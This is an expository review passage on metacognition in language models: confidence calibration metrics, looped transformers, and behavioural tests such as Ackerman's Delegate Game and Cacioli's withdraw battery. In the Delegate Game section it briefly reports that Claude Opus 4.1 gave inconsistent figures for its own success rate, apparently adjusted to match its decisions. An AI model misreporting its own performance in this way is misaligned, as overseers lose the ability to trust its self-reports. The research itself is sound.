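Psychologists built networks that evaluate other networks well before large language models existed. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) starts from Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's distinction between knowledge *in* a network and knowledge *for* it. A network that recognises digits has knowledge about their shapes in its weights, but can use it only to recognise digits. Cleeremans and colleagues therefore trained a second network on the first one's internal activations to bet high when the first was right and low when it was wrong.

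The results show that good betting can easily mislead, because a good part of the second network's success needs only the first network's overall success rate, with no information about the particular answer. Early in training, the first network misread most of the ten digits, and the second did well by betting low nearly every time. When the first network reached 50% correct, the second network's betting was no better than chance. It improved again as the first network became more accurate and the second switched to betting high.

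In two of the three simulations in *Know thyself*, by Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), the first network had to reproduce its input, and a comparator subtracted input from output to give the second network a pattern of errors. They contrast this with accounts in which confidence depends on the strength of the signal that produced the answer. They also found that the second network's skill at betting transferred to a new task, though weakly. After training the second network on random patterns, they froze it, reset the first network and trained the first network briefly to tell letter strings that followed an artificial grammar from strings that broke it. The first network was then right on 72% of strings, and the second network bet high on 51% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

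Another simulation imitated blindsight, in which patients with damage to the visual cortex locate objects that they report not seeing. The first network was right 80% of the time with clear stimuli and 78.5% with noisy ones. The share of advantageous bets (high on right answers, low on wrong ones) fell from 66% to 48.5%, which still seems better than chance, although Pasquali and colleagues describe it as chance. With noisy stimuli the system bet high on 37% of right answers and only 9% of wrong ones, and random bets with the same overall share of high bets would have been advantageous just 39% of the time. Most of the fall occurred because the system bet high less often, and some because it discriminated less well between right and wrong answers.

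A comparator also needs something to compare the answer with. The first network's task was to reproduce its input, so the input was also the correct output. A language model's prompt gives it something to compare its answer with when it has to copy a passage or meet a stated word limit. When the model names a capital city from memory, the prompt doesn't contain the correct answer.

In the third simulation, a card-gambling task, the second network read the first one's internal activations, as in the 2007 paper. That paper describes the arrangement as wholly independent of the first network's causal chain, while the 2010 paper describes it as embedded in that chain, because the bets depend on what the first network has learned for its task. Both descriptions are defensible, since the second network is a separate component but gets all its information from the first network's representations.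 A probe on a language model's activations is likewise a separate component that gets all its information from the model's representations.

The betting networks never influenced the network they were evaluating. Pasquali and colleagues assume that such representations also allow top-down control, but they didn't simulate it.

### Models that loop over their own layers

Some recent models relax the rule that information only moves upwards. A *looped* or *recurrent-depth* transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. In the notation of Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, the state after each loop is

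h(r + 1) = F(h(r)),

where F is the shared block. The result of one loop returns to the bottom of the block as a full vector, without going through a token. A signal of doubt from the top of loop 3 could therefore change what the lowest layer of the block does in loop 4, before the model has written anything. In theory, loops can also replace written steps. Le and colleagues cite a construction by Saunshi and colleagues in which m loops reproduce m steps of written reasoning, although it also needs m extra token positions and a wider network.

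More loops help up to a point. In the model Huginn, going from 8 to 16 loops raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 58.5% to 64.7%, but going to 32 raised it only to 65.2%. Stopping at the right time would save computation, and a rule for stopping looks a lot like a built-in meta level, since it uses the state of the computation to determine whether to continue. One rule tested on Huginn uses the change in the model's predictions from one loop to the next, a measure of progress like the one Callaway and colleagues' model uses to determine when to stop trying to recall a memory. The Ouro models instead have a trained gate, a small network that outputs a probability of stopping after each loop.

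According to Le and colleagues, the released code for Ouro always runs all the loops and uses the gate only to choose which loop's prediction to return, so the gate doesn't affect how much the model computes.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, tested whether a trained gate decides when to stop looping better than a simple confidence rule does. They trained small models with up to six loops on modular arithmetic. Models trained without a gate reached 95% accuracy after an average of 1.4 loops when the margin between their two best-scoring answers determined when they stopped. Models trained with a gate needed 2.8 or 3.6 loops, depending on the type of gate. In twelve comparisons on Ouro, the best simple rule was more accurate than the model's own gate five times and used fewer loops seven times, though many of the accuracy differences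 were small.

The way the gate is trained explains much of its poor performance on arithmetic. During joint training, the gate's stopping probabilities also determine how much each loop's errors count, so the gate shapes the states it is meant to read. To separate these two roles, Popescu and colleagues froze trained models and fitted new gates that could read the states but not alter them. The new gates worked well on models trained without a gate but did no better than the originals on jointly trained models, so the problem was in the states. A gate can therefore be a separate component and still be closely tied to the answering process. The gates also appeared to extract little that a first-order signal, such as the margin between two answers, didn't already supply.

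Stopping early also affects later monitoring. If Huginn stops after two loops on one token and runs four on a later token, the later token can attend only to the two-loop version of the earlier one. In another design, Mixture-of-Recursions, the later token's deeper loops can't attend to the earlier token at all.

### Description, function and anatomy

One could argue that the levels exist only in our description of the model. Layer 25 may evaluate an answer at the newline and then help choose an ordinary word at the next position. Nelson and Narens require that the object level have no model of the meta level, which is hard to apply when the same weights take both roles in turn. On this view, "meta level" is an analyst's name for whichever part of the computation comes later and concerns correctness.

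That view can be tested. If the levels were only a way of describing the model, no intervention should be able to change the evaluation without also changing the answering process. If one reliably does, the label refers to something in the model, whether or not any layer is dedicated to it.

The opposing view is that function is what counts. Psychology offers some support, because the case for metacognition in humans never depended on a dedicated organ. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) review research on confidence and error monitoring in *Metacognition in human decision-making* and conclude that both rely on further processing within the systems that made the decision. Fleming and Daw also cite evidence for more specialised parts. Patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex did the task as well as before, but their confidence tracked their accuracy less well. But that finding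 is persuasive because one ability changed without the other, and researchers can look for the same pattern in a network with no dedicated parts.

A function can also appear without a component designed for it. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained small agents to cooperate by sending each other tokens over a channel that sometimes echoed their messages back. The agents had no module for representing themselves, yet they learned to detect when the message that came back differed from the one they had meant to send. They did so only when they had the echo, which a language model always has because the tokens it has already written are part of its input.

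Architecture still limits which functions are possible. A standard transformer can't reconsider the first word of its answer in light of the whole answer unless it has first drafted that answer in tokens, which may be hidden from the user. A looped model can at best reduce the number of tokens the draft needs. When a standard model immediately gives a wrong answer and corrects it in the next sentence, its monitoring may have detected the error as early as the architecture allowed.

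## Behavioural tests of monitoring: does confidence track correctness?

Testing whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones does not require access to its activations, so much of the evidence about commercial models comes from such tests.

### Ways to measure confidence

Answer probability, such as the 0.69 for "Canberra" in the earlier example, shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the average log-probability per token:

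confidence = (1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens),

where L is the number of tokens in the answer. For "Canberra", this corresponds to a probability of 0.83 per token.

Both versions have trouble with open-ended questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that one answer can have many wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so a model may be sure of the fact and still give each wording a low probability. In their alternative, *P(True)*, the model is given the question and its own answer in a second prompt and asked whether the answer is true or false. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to "True".

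A researcher can also ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples name Canberra, the confidence is 0.7. At temperature 1, this share estimates the total probability that the model gives Canberra as its answer, in any wording. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, compare the method to Koriat's theory that people feel sure when the candidate answers they generate agree. But in this method the researcher counts the answers, and the model may have no record of their agreement.

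Verbal confidence is the easiest measure to collect. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes ratings the model writes before its reasoning, which can depend only on the question, from ratings it writes afterwards, which can also depend on the reasoning. A forecast made before any attempt to answer is a separate measure. Kadavath and colleagues call theirs *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know" the answer.

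These measures can disagree. According to Steyvers and Peters, confidence based on token probabilities usually distinguishes correct from incorrect answers better than verbal confidence does, so models' stated confidence omits some of the information in their probabilities.

### Ten answers, two sets of ratings

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table shows two sets of confidence ratings that it might give.

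| Answers | Correct? | Ratings A | Ratings B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Yes | 80% | 99% |
| 5–7 | Yes | 60% | 99% |
| 8 | No | 80% | 95% |
| 9–10 | No | 60% | 95% |

Ratings A are perfectly calibrated: four of the five answers rated 80% are right, and so are three of the five rated 60%. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

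ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. For ratings A, the ECE is 0. Ratings B all fall in the top bin, with a mean of 97.8% and an accuracy of 70%, so the ECE is 0.278.

Discrimination gives the opposite ranking. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. With ratings A, the right answer has the higher rating in 8 pairs, the same rating in 10 and the lower rating in 3, so AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62. With ratings B, the right answer has the higher rating in all 21 pairs, so AUROC is 1.

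Ratings B are more useful to anyone who knows the pattern, because they can discard every answer rated below 97%. Bad calibration is also easier to repair. A user with a record of past results can read 95% as "almost certainly wrong", but relabelling 80% and 60% won't separate the right answers in ratings A from the wrong ones.

A third measure, the *Brier score*, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns. Ratings A score 0.20 and ratings B score 0.27, so A also does better on this measure, even though it separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

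### The 2022 starting point

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. A model can choose among listed options just by comparing them, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether any of them is right.

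P(True) separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones, and did so better for larger models. Accuracy improved when the prompt also showed five of the model's own sampled answers to the question, though the improvement was smaller for long answers such as computer programs. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. A model has difficulty detecting its own mistakes, perhaps because they are answers it judges plausible.

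For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an extra output added, to predict the share that were correct. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on story completion, where it gave low scores to nearly everything. Training on four kinds of task raised its AUROC on story completion to 0.85. The ability learned from trivia alone therefore carried over only partly to other tasks.

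A version of the model trained further on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5, which evens out the probabilities, largely fixed this on three tests.

### Keeping accuracy apart from monitoring

AUROC has a weakness of its own, because it rises when the task gets easier for the model. Psychologists deal with this problem through signal detection theory, which Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, apply to language models. In one of their tasks, a model reads a sentence and decides whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. The hit rate H is the share of altered sentences that the model calls altered, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of intact sentences that it calls altered. Sensitivity and response bias are then

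d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, d′ is 2 and c is 0. A model that calls sentences altered more reluctantly might have an H of 69% and an F of 7%. Its d′ is still about 2, but its c is 0.5. The two models see the difference equally well and need different amounts of evidence before they report it.

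Two ideal observers whose confidence uses all of the evidence behind their answers and nothing else monitor equally efficiently, but their AUROCs can differ. If both are unbiased, one with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66, while one with a d′ of 3 is right 93% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.90. The second has a higher AUROC because its evidence is better, so its errors mostly occur when that evidence is weak.

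*Meta-d′* corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the model gave. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual d′ gives the *M-ratio*, which is 1 for both ideal observers. A model with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75, so its confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind its answers.

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence was informative but always fell short of the ideal. AUROC had a correlation of 0.9 with d′. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks even though the M-ratio didn't differ significantly. In one comparison, Mistral judging whether sentences came from speech or writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC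 than DeepSeek judging whether sentences were positive or negative.

### Four models and 224,000 trials

The M-ratio requires a choice between two alternatives, which a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't offer. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that some researchers treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives instead. They then calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which pushes the M-ratio towards 1 however well the model monitors itself.

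Cacioli instead uses a measure from information theory,

I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness),

which is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. It is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if confidence always reveals whether the answer is right. The study gave four small open-weight models 8,000 factual questions from two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, at seven sampling temperatures each, or 224,000 trials in all. Confidence was the average log-probability per token. These are the results at temperature 1:

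| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 48% | 0.85 | 30% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 0.79 | 21% | 9% |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 58% | 0.83 | 26% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63% | 0.76 | 15% | 11% |

The first two versions of the study reported that the models' ranking by monitoring was the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. The third version, from July 2026, withdraws this claim. The automatic scorer had rejected many correct answers that came inside a longer sentence, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After a correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and it fell from first to third in monitoring.

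The rank correlation between accuracy and monitoring is now −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, even −0.80 means little, because a third of all possible orderings would give a correlation at least that strong in either direction. Cacioli also describes Gemma-2 as the least informative model on both collections, but Mistral is lower on Natural Questions in the study's own figures.

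The correction is relevant to other studies because both answer probability and a scorer's mistakes can vary with an answer's length and phrasing. Confidence may then seem to predict the model's errors when it partly predicts the scorer's. The new scorer also makes mistakes. In a further check by hand, 18% of the answers it rejected were right.

Other findings still held. Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions in all four models. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy but, in three models, hardly changed how informative confidence was. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 48% to 74% for the Llama base model and from 63% to 80% for Gemma-2. Llama gained more from this filtering, though Gemma-2 remained more accurate.

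### The rating scale changes the result

Another problem with verbal confidence is that models use very few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. The three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 favoured 95 and was right on 85% of the questions it gave that rating.

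Changing the rating scale changed the measured monitoring, although accuracy stayed about the same. Every model's M-ratio was 0.03 to 0.08 higher on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. On a scale from 60 to 100, all of them did worse, and GPT-5.2 fell from 0.92 to 0.69. The models' ratings clustered near the top of that range. With odd limits such as 0 and 73, the models still tended to give multiples of five. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, one model put 21% of its ratings clearly outside it.

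The M-ratios deserve caution because Dai and Wang computed d′ from the confidence ratings, a practice Cacioli rejects. The clustering doesn't depend on that calculation. A verbal rating reflects both whatever information the model has about its answer and its habits of writing numbers, and either may cause a poor score.

### Results on recent commercial models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions. A quarter of these were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% has a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

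Gemini and the volunteer scored nearly the same, but their monitoring differed greatly. Gemini was right on 82.7% of questions and the volunteer on 70.5%. If each had stated their overall accuracy every time, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying the rating from question to question therefore improved Gemini's score by 0.040 and the volunteer's by 0.103. One volunteer can't represent people in general. Steyvers and Peters, reviewing earlier comparisons, report that people and models tend to be similarly overconfident and can tell their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well.

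Calibration also depends heavily on the task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence rating of 90% or more, and 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. Of the answers it rated at 90% or more, 95% were right, compared with 65% of those it rated between 80% and 89%. Treating each band of ratings as a single value gives an AUROC of about 0.72 for Fable 5 and 0.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although differences within the top band may carry some information about correctness.

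*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested the same two models on matching pieces of writing to their writers' ages. Fable 5 was underconfident, with 94% of its matches right and an average confidence of 67%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time, with an average confidence of 64%. Whether a model appears overconfident therefore depends on the task, and it also depends on how answers are graded. Sánchez found that the scorer had rejected right answers in unexpected formats, and that provisional corrections lowered the share of wrong answers with ratings of 80% or more from 72% to about half.

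The hardest test of forecasting so far used open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. It then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, which is respectable because the model had already excluded the problems it gave itself little chance of settling, and those are usually the easiest failures to predict.

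### What a correlation with correctness leaves open

A model could produce all of these results without a separate evaluator. The ideal observer with a d′ of 3 had an AUROC of 0.90, even though it is a first-order system whose confidence came entirely from the evidence it used to choose its answers. An M-ratio above 1 would be stronger evidence of a separate evaluator, because confidence would then contain information that was not used to choose the answer. But a model could also get such information by continuing to process the question after answering, and the models that Servajean and Servajean tested had M-ratios below 1 on every task.

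The results also don't show that a model uses the signal. A researcher calculates Cacioli's measure of confidence from the output probabilities, and no layer of the network has access to the resulting number. Verbal confidence is stronger evidence because the model writes the number itself, so some information about correctness must have reached the computation that produced it. But a model can write "60%" beside an answer and still give that answer in the same form as it would at 95%.

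It is also unclear how much of the information is specific to the model rather than about which questions are hard. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) asks whether models that learn to predict their own accuracy assess their knowledge or rely on superficial signals, which may fail on unfamiliar questions. Kadavath and colleagues looked for model-specific knowledge in two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own success slightly better than the other's.

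## Behavioural tests of control: withholding, delegating and changing an answer

Tests of control let a model act on its uncertainty, such as by withdrawing an answer or passing the question on, and measure whether it does so more often when it is wrong. Most of the designs come from research on human memory and on animals.

### The choice to volunteer an answer

A witness under oath has to decide, for each detail that comes to mind, whether to report it or say "I don't remember". In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) model this decision in two steps. The person estimates the probability that their best available answer is right (monitoring), then volunteers it if that probability reaches a threshold set by the payoffs (control). If a right answer gains g, a wrong one loses c and silence gains nothing, volunteering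 does at least as well on average as silence when the probability is at least c/(g + c).

To measure the two steps separately, they gave 71 students the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. In the first round, the students had to answer every question and rate each answer's chance of being right. In the second round, they could skip questions. Some students gained one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, so their best threshold was 50%. The others gained one shekel for a right answer but lost ten for a wrong answer, so their best threshold was 91%.

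Among the students who had to recall the answers rather than pick them from a list, 47% of first-round answers were right. Once they could skip questions, 76% of the answers they gave were right under the light penalty and 88% under the heavy one. But they also withheld some right answers, so they answered only about 38% of the questions correctly. Across both versions of the test, the thresholds that best fitted the students' choices averaged 61% under the light penalty and 84% under the heavy one, so the students responded to the penalty, though less than the payoffs warranted.

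Their choices followed their confidence closely, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in the recall group, where 1 is perfect. The correlation between confidence and correctness was lower, at 0.87. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith widened this difference by adding deceptive questions, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. On these questions, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.26, compared with 0.90 on ordinary ones, but the correlation between confidence and volunteering was still 0.88. The students relied on their confidence almost as much as usual when deciding whether to answer, even though it barely indicated whether they were right.

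An experimenter who saw only which deceptive questions the students skipped would find little relation between skipping and correctness, and might blame the students' control. Many tests of language models record only this final choice to answer or skip.

### Opt-out tests and the case for watching behaviour

Animals can't say that they don't remember, so researchers study their choices instead. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes a common method, in which a monkey can take a memory test for a large reward or decline it for a small but certain one. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a betting task in which Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys pick out a picture they had seen before and then choose between two icons. One icon gave a large reward if the monkey was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the other always gave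 a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

Ackerman (2025) points out in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that language models are trained on a vast range of introspective writing, so they can produce convincing expressions of doubt by imitation. An unfamiliar game with a goal gives a model less to imitate. If the model declines the questions it would probably get wrong, information about its likely errors must have influenced its choice of action, and not only its confidence ratings.

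However, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews several explanations for opting out that don't involve metacognition. An animal may have learned which kinds of stimuli to avoid. It may choose the decline button only because no answer attracts it strongly, which the paper calls response competition. Or it may react to risk, or to a feeling such as anxiety, without being aware that it is uncertain. Researchers control for learned associations by testing animals on new tasks, and for response competition by moving the choice before or after the test, so that declining and answering are never options at the same time. Apes and macaques still express confidence accurately under these conditions. The first two explanations have close counterparts in language models.

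### The Delegate Game

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a simulated teammate. The goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions and shows which ones the teammate got right, so the model can estimate the teammate's ability. It should delegate when the teammate is more likely to answer correctly than it is.

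Each model had already answered all the questions in a baseline test, so Ackerman could check whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong. Because a model might also delegate questions that merely look hard, Ackerman controlled for topic, length, the share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. Some models also estimated how many college-educated people would know each answer, which was another control. The remaining relation between baseline result and delegation is a partial correlation, which is 0 if the baseline result adds nothing to predicting the choice and 1 if it determines the choice completely.

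Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation between a model's choices and correctness was 0.3. Correctness therefore accounted for at most 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in choices that surface cues left unexplained. Many models did better than chance on some question sets, but few did on all four.

Correctness is a crude standard for judging delegation choices, though, because a model can use a poor signal perfectly and still delegate the wrong questions. In the baseline tests, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers only poorly to moderately. Ackerman therefore also compared delegation choices on multiple-choice questions with the entropy of the baseline probabilities (how evenly they were spread over the options). The best partial correlation was nearly 0.5, which corresponds to about 25% of the remaining variation. Newer models generally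 did better on both measures.

Response competition alone could produce this result, because the delegate option is one more token competing with the answers. Suppose the delegate token always has a weight of 1 and the four answers share a weight of 3. If the model strongly favours one answer, that answer may have a weight of 2.7, and the model chooses it. If the model has no favourite, each answer has a weight of 0.75, and the model chooses the delegate token. The model then delegates exactly when it is unsure, without evaluating its uncertainty.

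Ackerman tested whether direct competition between tokens explained the relation between entropy and delegation. In this version of the task, the model first outputs only a choice to answer or delegate, and sees the question again if it chooses to answer. The relation became weaker but generally remained in the selected models tested this way. The control rules out direct competition between tokens, but a simple threshold on entropy, which is a first-order signal, would produce the same behaviour.

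Good use of the signal should make the team better than either of its members. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, with teams that beat their better member by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Most teams did substantially worse than their better member, partly because models were generally reluctant to delegate. OpenAI's models were the most reluctant, and some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Models also misread surface cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

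The game's results also support Ackerman's preference for judging models by what they do rather than what they say about themselves. In most comparisons, the model's stated confidence was more closely related to how hard the question looked, and its choice to delegate was more closely related to entropy. When Claude Opus 4.1 was allowed to explain its choices, it put its success rate on the 50 earlier questions at 22%, 64% and 36% in three different explanations. Ackerman suggests that the model adjusted either the figure or the decision so that the two matched.

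### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict its own answer, rather than whether it can judge if that answer is right. The model is given a question from its baseline test, told that its earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and instructed to choose a different one. The prompt doesn't show the earlier answer, so to follow the instruction the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

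Models also change their answers for no good reason when the wording of a prompt changes. On questions that they chose to answer in the Delegate Game, their answers differed from the baseline nearly 30% of the time. The Second Chance Game therefore has a control prompt, which reads "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." The score is

lift = (change rate in the game − change rate with the control prompt) / (1 − change rate with the control prompt).

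If a model changes 20% of its answers under the control prompt and 52% in the game, its lift is (0.52 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 40%. Many models had a positive lift, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have.

A model could raise its score without knowing its earlier answer, and Ackerman considers three ways of doing so:

- Picking at random. This would leave accuracy at chance on questions the model had first got wrong, but every model with a raised change rate did better than chance on them.
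- Picking an implausible option. A model doing this would have no reason to favour its second choice from the baseline test, yet most models did favour it.
- Making the choice noisier. Noise would also favour the second choice, since that is the option most easily tipped into first place. But it would spread the probabilities more evenly than at baseline, and this happened in several models, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3.

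GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose results fitted none of these strategies on either set of multiple-choice questions. They seem able to represent their leading candidate answer and suppress it. This is a narrow kind of control over the output, because the prompt already indicates that the answer is wrong and the model doesn't have to judge its own accuracy.

A system that looks ahead to its own answer should also change it whenever it is sure what that answer is, and fail only when it can't tell. Instead, the models changed their answers more often on questions where their baseline probabilities were spread out. Weak suppression would explain this, because a small reduction in probability is enough to displace an answer that was only slightly more likely than the others, but not one that was much more likely.

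### Keeping or withdrawing an answer: twenty models

The largest comparison of recent models is Cacioli's battery of 524 questions, given to 20 models. Five of its six tasks cover learning, calibration, social reasoning, attention and the comparison of quantities. A typical question asks whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it is correct. The main measure is the withdraw delta,

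P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right).

The delta depends on the threshold as well as on the monitoring. Suppose the model in the earlier example, with 40 wrong answers and 60 right ones, withdraws every answer whose confidence is below some level. One set of confidence ratings could then produce all of these results:

| Withdraws answers rated below | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | Withdraw delta |
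|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never withdraws) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 0 points |
| 20% | 4 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 10 points |
| 50% | 24 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 50 points |
| 90% | 38 of 40 | 45 of 60 | 20 points |

The monitoring is the same in every row. A low delta can therefore result from a poor signal, choices that ignore the signal, or an extreme threshold.

The next table gives results for some of the models. Its last column comes from the sixth task, where the model first chose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline.

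| Model | Average withdraw delta, five tasks | Chose to answer directly, sixth task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4 points | 98.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +31.6 points | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | +27.9 points | 98.6% |
| Gemma 27B | +10.9 points | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 point | At least 97% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Withdrew 91–99% of answers on each task | Declined 98.6% |

*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, finds that four Gemini models kept nearly all their answers, including between 91% and 97% of the wrong ones. These choices alone can't show whether the models have a signal of their errors that doesn't affect what they keep, but there is separate evidence of such a signal in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, its stated confidence had one of the two best scores and varied usefully from question to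 question. Monitoring without control is therefore a reasonable guess for that model, although the evidence comes from different questions. The published sample questions also contain no mention of a penalty for keeping a wrong answer, so the four models had little reason to withdraw any.

DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly all its answers, although it was right on every question in four of the five tasks. It withdrew 37% of its right answers while also betting that they were correct. No other model did both on more than 0.6% of questions. R1's withdrawals therefore can't simply reflect low confidence. The second analysis gives R1 a delta of −87 points, as if it withdrew right answers and kept wrong ones. But R1 made few mistakes on the first five tasks, so much of this figure may come from the sixth, where it declined almost every question.

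High scores can also be unreliable when a model makes few mistakes. Sonnet's largest delta, 93 points, was on comparing quantities, where it got 97.7% of 88 questions right and so made only two mistakes. The published figures imply that it withdrew both of them, along with 6 of its 86 right answers. If it had kept one of the two, its average over the five tasks would have dropped from 39 to about 29 points, moving it from first place to fourth. GLM-5's delta of 59 points on social reasoning similarly depends on five mistakes.

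Each model was tested on each question only once, so there is no direct measure of how much the results would vary between runs, but Cacioli's simulations give some idea. In these, a model that keeps or withdraws answers at random has an average delta of zero across all 524 questions, with a standard deviation of 7 points. A delta over the whole battery therefore has to be around 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and a delta from a single task with only a few mistakes has to be much larger.

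Cacioli sorts the models into three profiles: blanket confidence (at least 95% kept), blanket withdrawal (at most 10% kept) and selective sensitivity (a delta of at least 15 points). Moving these cutoffs by five points reclassifies 9 or 10 of the 20 models, which is hard to reconcile with Cacioli's description of the cutoffs as lying on a "stability plateau". The profiles usefully describe extreme cases like Gemini 3.1 Pro and R1, but a model near a cutoff could easily have been classified differently.

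The broader finding is more secure because it doesn't depend on the profiles. Cacioli's second analysis excludes four models whose choices look uninformative. In 14 of the other 16, the decision to keep an answer was significantly correlated with correctness, with an average correlation of 0.18. Most of these models withdraw wrong answers more readily than right ones, but only slightly.

### Choices before and after answering

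Sonnet and GPT-5.4 withdrew wrong answers selectively but almost never asked for a hint. Gemma 27B often asked for hints or declined but was less selective about withdrawing. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the withdraw delta and the share of questions answered directly was only 0.17. Cacioli suggests that evaluating a finished answer and regulating effort in advance are separate abilities.

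This is plausible, because a model that has already answered can examine its answer as well as the question. Subias and colleagues note that humans and other animals seem to use different mechanisms for judgments made before and after a test.

The correlation is weak evidence for a split. With only 20 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.57, so a fairly strong positive relation is possible. The two measures also differ in kind. The withdraw delta compares right with wrong answers, but the share of direct answers does not depend on which questions the model answered directly, so a model that asked for hints at random would count as regulating its effort.

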